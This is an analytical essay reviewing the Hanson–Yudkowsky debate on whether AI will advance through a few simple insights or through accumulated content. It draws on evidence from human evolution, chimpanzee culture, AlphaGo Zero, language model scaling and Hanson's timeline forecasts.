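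Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would work like a brain, argued for a simple core of intelligence in 2025. He thinks the size of the genome is relevant but considers another argument stronger. People can learn rocket engineering, though nothing like it existed when their brains evolved. Evolution can't have prepared them for it except in very general ways, such as by building in assumptions that patterns tend to recur and that things are made of other things. Byrnes doesn't see how a method that relies only on such broad assumptions could be impossibly complicated. He thought researchers would probably discover it within 25 years.

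Byrnes accepts that parts of the brain are complicated. Something in it specifies exactly which muscles to contract to vomit, and he expects nobody to understand every such detail until after superintelligence arrives. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he argues that this needn't delay AI, because if a circuit does something useful, people can find out what it does and why that helps, and then write their own code to do it.

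The rocket example is a real problem for the idea that evolution filled the brain with a module for each kind of task. Hanson can reply that people build rockets by combining older modules, such as those for handling objects and for language, but he would then need to explain what combines them so well. The example also partly supports his view, because engineers don't work out rocketry alone. They learn it from teachers and books, which contain what thousands of people discovered over centuries. A simple method of learning may be necessary for rocket engineering, but so is a great deal of accumulated knowledge.

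### Chimpanzees and culture

Yudkowsky's other evidence from biology came from chimpanzees. He said they have almost exactly the same brain areas as humans, and some areas are just larger in humans. The two lines separated about five million years ago, which he thought was too little time for evolution to build much new machinery. If a mechanism needs ten genes and each is present in half the population, only about one individual in a thousand has all ten. Evolution therefore has to build complex mechanisms gradually, establishing one piece before it can make use of the next.

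He also mentioned an estimate that natural selection can add about one bit of information to a genome per generation, though he knew of another argument for a higher figure. Five million years at twenty years a generation is 250,000 generations, which would add about 31 kilobytes, or fewer than 800 lines of code. Smigrodzki guessed that the change from chimpanzee to human took even less, perhaps 9 kilobytes.

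Yet only humans do science. Yudkowsky acknowledged that chimpanzees have their own skills, such as fishing for ants with a stick, but said there is no branch of science in which they do better than humans because they have more relevant content. He also mentioned Kanzi, a bonobo that picked up some human communication as an infant by watching researchers teach his mother. This was remarkable, but it didn't enable Kanzi to do science. Yudkowsky concluded that a small difference in architecture had made an enormous difference in ability.

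Hanson first replied that chimpanzees are hard to domesticate. He said people use only a few animal species for work because most won't take orders, even when they are clever enough to understand them. Asked whether domesticated chimpanzees would make good scientists, he said many laboratory jobs don't require much intelligence. These answers explain why chimpanzees don't have simple jobs, but not why they don't make discoveries.

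His second reply, in *Debating Yudkowsky*, was much stronger. He attributed human dominance to the accumulation of insights through culture. Chimpanzees have some culture, but language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, and free hands and wider travels gave people more use for it. Hanson thought culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough support for it, after which each generation can build on the last. He said a group of people with improved brains living alone in a forest would still lose out to the rest of humanity, which would have far more accumulated knowledge.

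The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the fullest case for this explanation in *The Secret of Our Success*. According to Open Philanthropy's notes of its 2016 conversation with Hanson, Henrich thinks cultural evolution, and not simply the small genetic difference from other primates, was the main reason humans came to dominate. Culture can hold far more than genes can, and people can share it more widely. Hanson noted in 2011 that the first humans couldn't immediately support a larger population than before. Instead, the population they could support grew faster, as one would expect if the new ability mainly helped discoveries spread.

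A study published in 2024 suggests that chimpanzees have part of this ability. For three months, no chimpanzee at a sanctuary in Zambia could get the food out of a puzzle box. Researchers then trained one animal in each of two groups, and 14 others learned from them how to do it. This shows that chimpanzees can learn from others what they don't work out for themselves. It fits Hanson's claim that they have culture but not enough of it, though it doesn't show what would have given them enough.

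Culture explains the gap between humans and chimpanzees better than raw individual cleverness does. But architecture is still part of the explanation, because a chimpanzee raised among people doesn't absorb their culture as a child does. Hanson granted at Jane Street that "something happened" to humans and that it might have been architectural, but he asked how many more such changes there could be. Yudkowsky thought one or two would be enough.

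Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether the general factor, psychologists' name for what different mental tests have in common, points to a single underlying ability. Hanson said it could come from shared modules, from brain chemistry that affects everything at once, or from clever people tending to have children with people who are clever in other ways. The factor is poor evidence for either side because it measures differences between people. Yudkowsky stressed that people all have the same mental machinery, so those differences can't show how many parts the machinery has.

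### A short method for acquiring content

Together, this evidence gives Yudkowsky a better objection than the genome argument alone. Adults depend on far more content than their genes could hold. They acquire it using an inborn design that fits into tens of megabytes, and the change that let them acquire so much more than chimpanzees may have been very small. So at least one compact method for acquiring content exists. It probably isn't the best possible one, because it evolved recently and had to work with nerve cells.

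Hanson can therefore be right that a powerful mind needs a vast amount of content but wrong about foom, if one project finds a better method of acquiring that content. Yudkowsky argued that humans had already demonstrated such a method, since people can now produce in hours the kind of content that took evolution millions of years.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy held a more cautious version of this view. Its staff thought, based partly on conversations with AI researchers, that a few more advances about as important as deep learning might solve most of the remaining problems in reaching human-level AI. A few learning algorithms would then generate the rest of the complexity.

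Hanson answered that young AI researchers tend to be too optimistic, and that the past fifty years of ordinary software were the best guide to how much one insight can do. Google's advances, for example, gave it a large lead in its own industry but a small one relative to the world economy. He also said that models in economics and the social sciences sometimes contain quantities that could drive one another into explosive growth, but rarely do in reality. None of these answers deals directly with a method of learning. Google's search engine didn't learn to run other industries, and a system that could learn to do so wouldn't be ordinary software.

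His answer about copying and trade is better. He argues that a single AI could gain a decisive advantage only if it didn't need to trade or cooperate with anyone in any area. The human case partly supports him, because the ability to acquire culture didn't let any one person outgrow the rest. Its benefits came from many people learning from one another over thousands of years. Unlike the species that early humans displaced, rival AI projects can often copy one another and trade.

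Hanson also thought that a large and varied community of AIs might advance faster through something like cultural evolution, though he noted that computers have long been able to share knowledge easily. This possibility doesn't clearly favour global growth. Human culture had to spread across many households and countries because each brain is slow and can't be copied, but one company could run the whole community on its own computers and keep what the AIs learned to itself.

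## What AlphaGo Zero and language models show

### A Go program that learned without people

In October 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. People had accumulated knowledge of Go for centuries, so the program was a small test of whether a simple learning method could replace accumulated content.

Earlier versions of AlphaGo had used two neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers. One network proposed moves, the other judged positions, and DeepMind started their training on games between human experts. AlphaGo Zero had one network that did both jobs. It started with random numbers and the rules of Go, and improved by repeating a loop:

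1. The network looks at a position and estimates how promising each move is and who will probably win.
2. A search procedure uses these estimates to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess.
3. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its guesses come closer to the moves the search chose and to the game's actual result.
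5. The better network then guides a better search.

AlphaGo Zero was superhuman after three days and 4.9 million games. A person playing one game an hour without stopping would need about 560 years to play as many.

Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side. The program had thrown away "all the mighty human edifice of Go knowledge" and played better without it. As he understood Hanson's theory, that kind of knowledge was supposed to prevent rapid gains. DeepMind also hadn't needed to buy specialised components from a market of suppliers. And in about two years, without any AI redesigning itself, computers had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human.

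Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI. He expected Hanson's supporters to reply that the real world contains many facts that even a very fast AI would find hard to learn. He thought they should state this assumption openly, so that everyone could watch for evidence against it.

The assumption is more reasonable than he made it sound. AlphaGo Zero used no human content, but it still needed a lot of content, which it produced by playing about five million games in three days. It could do so because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and check who won almost instantly. New medicines and new companies can't be tested nearly that fast. The program therefore shows that a short method can produce content very fast where trying things out is quick and easy.

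### Hanson's reply

Hanson agreed that architecture can matter a lot in a simple tool. He wrote that computer scientists already had many such tools, including methods for sorting lists and for fitting formulas to data. These are useful in many fields and far better than people at what they do, and Hanson saw AlphaGo Zero as another of them. But programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and their main difficulty is managing the complexity. Hanson doubted that AlphaGo Zero was the last tool AI would need, "or even remotely close to the last".

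One reader complained that Hanson was treating the result as no evidence. Hanson replied that he was treating it as the difference between having N simple general tools and N + 1. The reader answered that the new tool had made many complicated details of earlier Go programs unnecessary.

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, strengthened this objection. According to *Truth From Zero?*, it could learn any two-player game of strategy from the rules, and DeepMind used it for chess and shogi (Japanese chess). A tool that replaces many others matters more than one more addition to a list of tools. Still, DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game, and each network could play only that game. Hanson was right that this was far from the breadth of the world economy.

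### Measuring complexity in language models

Another reader, who found Hanson's view more convincing but was unsure, named two findings that would favour Yudkowsky: a scientific consensus that the brain is simple and much the same throughout, and long-run data showing AI systems becoming more capable "without any increase in complexity". Someone replied that this was a reasonable statement of the most relevant evidence. The second test also follows from Hanson's own post, where he wrote that the best evidence about how much complexity a broad system needs is how complex such systems turn out to be.

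Neuroscientists have reached no such consensus about the brain. Language models suit the other test because they are much broader than a Go program and have improved for years. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It stores its learned content in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published a program called nanoGPT that defines a language model in about 300 lines of code and trains it in about 300 more. It can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Meta's code defining the structure of Llama 3, its 2024 family of models, is also only a few hundred lines long. The table gives approximate sizes, assuming 40 bytes per line of code, 2 per weight and 4 per token.

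| Model | Code | Weights | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version | 600 lines to define and train it (24 kilobytes) | 124 million (250 megabytes) | 9 billion tokens (about 40 gigabytes) |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | A few hundred lines to define it | 405 billion (810 gigabytes) | 15 trillion tokens (60 terabytes) |

NanoGPT relies on a much larger library of standard routines, although Karpathy later trained the same model without it, in about a thousand lines. Spreading the work over thousands of chips takes far more code, but most of it manages the hardware. NanoGPT also omits the further training that developers give models after they have learned from text. Even so, the code for the basic method is very short, and it hardly grew between the two models. A programmer can add layers to a model by changing one number.

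Language models therefore pass the test if complexity means the length of the learning method, but not if it means everything the finished system contains, because the larger model has more than 3,000 times as many weights as the smaller one.

The length of the code indicates how much people have to invent, and a small team could plausibly improve a few hundred lines. The weights and the text indicate how much the system has to acquire. People wrote nearly all of that text. The novelist Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes, contrasts AlphaGo and other systems built for one purpose with language models, which got their unexpected range from "towering libraries of human writing".

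So Yudkowsky was wrong if he thought Go showed that AI could generally do without human knowledge. But he also argued that a machine might absorb this knowledge very quickly, and that has held up well. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 with about 31 million chip-hours, or roughly eleven weeks on 16,000 chips. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need some 85,000 years to read the same text. Such training is a general method for absorbing content, which is close to what Yudkowsky meant by a master trick. But many companies have this method, and it takes an enormous amount of hardware.

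### Where the gains came from

The AI researcher Rich Sutton later made an argument much like Hanson's point about cheap hardware in his essay "The Bitter Lesson". Economist Writing Every Day's *Learning the Bitter Lesson at EconLog* (2026) explains Sutton's finding that researchers keep building human expertise into their programs, and these programs keep losing to methods that make better use of growing computing power. In chess, for example, fast search on special hardware beat programs built around chess knowledge. Sutton's history supports Hanson's point about hardware but counts against writing content in by hand, as Cyc's staff did.

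Language models fit the same pattern. Meta kept the design of Llama 3 close to that of its predecessors and attributed most of the improvement to better data and larger scale.

Better algorithms have also helped, and much of that help may have come from one idea. Earlier research estimated that new algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to identify the sources of this gain. They removed individual innovations from small models to measure what each contributed, and estimated the effect of others from published work. Together, these innovations explained a factor of less than 100.

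They then compared models of different sizes and found that most of the gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time, while a transformer can process all the tokens of a passage together. The transformer's advantage grows with computing power, so small models benefit much less. With this included, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain.

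The transformer counts against Hanson's claim that large architectural insights are rare and contribute little. It was a large insight, and it helped with text, images and speech alike. But it was so useful only because developers had a great deal of hardware. Google researchers published the design in 2017, and other companies built their own models with it, so its inventors gained no lasting lead. A big insight therefore led to global growth, a combination that neither man stressed.

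More recent gains have come from several directions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names four drivers that he expected in 2025 to keep working, and which so far have:

- pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text
- reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and training rewards success
- test-time compute, which means giving it more computation while it works on a problem
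- agent scaffolding, or software that lets it carry out many steps and use tools

Todd's list doesn't show how much each method contributed. All four methods are general, which favours Yudkowsky's view, but developers still have to supply them with suitable data, practice tasks and tools, and Hanson would count much of this as content.

### Tools and separate training tasks

The results of training models on many kinds of task would support Hanson's view if practice on each kind improved performance only on that kind, and Yudkowsky's if practice in a few areas made a model better at nearly everything.

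DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, described an example of such practice in January 2025. It took a model already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and gave it problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, whose answers a computer could check. DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions written by people at this stage. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 16 to 71 per cent. The training resembled AlphaGo Zero's, except that the model had first learned from human content. It worked on problems whose answers were easy to check, so it doesn't show that a model could learn to run a business in the same way.

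Forecasting allows a more direct comparison of special-purpose and general systems. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that start-ups' AI systems, which use special software for predicting events, now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. General models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind. The special software therefore helps, as Hanson would expect, but general models soon catch up. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each field needs its own large stock of components, unless general models acquire that stock during training.

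Tool use is mixed evidence for Hanson's view. A language model that can run programs, search the web and use a calculator is working with modules that thousands of people built. One defender of his view compared a mind made of such modules to a toolbox, in which no tool builds a whole wardrobe but a good set can build almost any furniture. But Hanson had said that the hard part of software was managing complicated combinations of tools. Language models trained by a single general method now do much of this themselves, choosing which tool to use and writing the code that connects one to another.

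Models' abilities are still uneven. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that they struggle with complex real-world tasks, and describes experiments in which AI managers run a real café and shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Hanson's theory can explain this well, since much of what a café manager knows never gets written down. But a learning method that works poorly outside tidy, checkable tasks would produce the same result.

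### The 2023 scoring of the debate

In 2023 one reader went through the debate book looking for predictions that events had since tested. He asked which man's followers would have been more surprised by what happened, and thought Hanson had done a little better overall.

| Disputed prediction | Who did better, in the reviewer's view |
|---|---|
| Cyc was a promising approach | Yudkowsky, who rejected it |
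| AI would come before brain emulation | Yudkowsky, by a small margin |
| AI systems could easily share learned content | Hanson |
| Improvements to one AI design would help others | Hanson |
| Powerful AI would need huge amounts of computing power | Hanson |
| AI would need the content of human civilisation | Unclear |
| A few insights, or a simple design, would be enough | Unclear |

The strongest evidence concerns computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's. Instead, developers in the following years used as much hardware as they could get. Some readers argued in his defense that people in 2008 would have gained more from today's research papers than from today's chips. Others noted that a laptop can run a small language model, but the small models were much weaker, and training them had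 taken far more computing power than a laptop has. A better method might still make powerful AI possible with little computing power, but no evidence yet supports his guess.

The reviewer's verdict on shared content is much less secure. He pointed out that nearly everyone now uses neural networks and engineers can reuse parts of one model in another, or even average the weights of two related ones. His critics replied that averaging generally works only on models that began their training together, and that developers usually train a new model from scratch. They thought Yudkowsky should have won this point. Supporters of the verdict answered that hobbyists were already improving open models by training them on GPT-4's answers.

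Knowledge passes between projects through shared text, published methods and the models' own output, though the critics are right that it doesn't pass between models in the neat modules Hanson described. This sharing is enough to support his claim about global growth, but it gives less support to his view of how minds are built.

The reviewer contrasted AlphaGo Zero with language models and with programs for the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, which he said had needed human data to get started. This is true of DeepMind's StarCraft program, but OpenAI's Dota program learned by playing against itself. The language models are much better evidence for Hanson's view because they are more general than any of the game programs.

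Hanson and Yudkowsky had not clearly defined the question about insights. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that GPT-4 improved on its predecessor through many small changes, which sounds like Hanson's view. One critic replied that the transformer was a very simple idea and that most of the later improvement came from more computing power. Yudkowsky has since said that Hanson's view implied something like GPT-3 shouldn't exist, and that reality turned out more extreme than his own position. The reviewer searched the book for the prediction Yudkowsky remembered making and couldn't find it. The fairest summary comes from another commenter, who thought that deep learning contradicted both men in different ways.

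### Hanson's forecasts of when

Hanson also expected human-level AI to take a very long time. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their field had moved towards human ability in the previous twenty years, and they typically said 5 to 10 per cent. At that rate, covering the full distance would take two to four centuries. In his reply about AlphaGo Zero, he repeated that human-level AI might take centuries. *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI Risk and Forecasting*, a summary of his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, gives his estimate as at least one century and perhaps several.

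Hanson didn't change his mind when language models became popular. In *When Will Computers Be Smarter than Humans?*, written when GPT-3 was in the news, he guessed that brain emulations were slightly more likely than language models to reach human level first. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which he expected an economic transition "sometime in the next few centuries", after which the world economy might double every few months.

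In 2023 Hanson added a deadline in an Overcoming Bias post, *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*. He argued that innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the economy, which would shrink once falling birth rates reduced the population. If an economy that has been doubling every D years starts halving every H years, its total output from then on equals what it would have produced in D × log₂(1 + H/D) more years of growth. With D = 23.9 and H = 60, that is about 43 years. Hanson added 30 years of growth before the decline and got about 73 years' worth of further innovation. He thought it would be "quite a challenge" to reach human-level AI with that much innovation.

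Progress since then has been far faster than these forecasts suggested. Todd found that superforecasters, the general public and AI experts had all underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call the current progress a "capabilities explosion" and link to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

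In a 2024 debate Hanson based his forecast on how quickly machines take over people's jobs, and said that human-level AI could be a century away. His opponent said he should look instead at how many fields AI had entered and how good it was in each. Change is still much slower by Hanson's measure. Moll and Imas think annual economic growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years, and suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a reasonable expectation. But slow growth doesn't justify a forecast about ability, because firms can take years to use what a machine can already do.

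Hanson's error came mostly from extrapolation. The claim that minds need a great deal of content doesn't imply any particular rate of progress, and he estimated the rate by assuming that a rough past average would continue. That assumption didn't fit his own view that AI advances as hardware gets cheaper, since spending on computing power was growing very fast. The content view partly contributed to the error, because centuries is a natural guess if people have to build or collect content piece by piece. Hanson underestimated how quickly one method could learn from what people had already written.

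Hanson took this learning for granted in mid-2026, when he argued against pausing AI development in the Overcoming Bias post *this time is always different*. He called AIs our descendants and wrote that people are making them "by distilling behaviors and ideals embodied in our texts", so they are inheriting human culture. He still rejected the idea that AIs will merge into a single agent. When a reader asked whether he had given up his forecast of decades or centuries, he replied, "I said nothing about timescales here."
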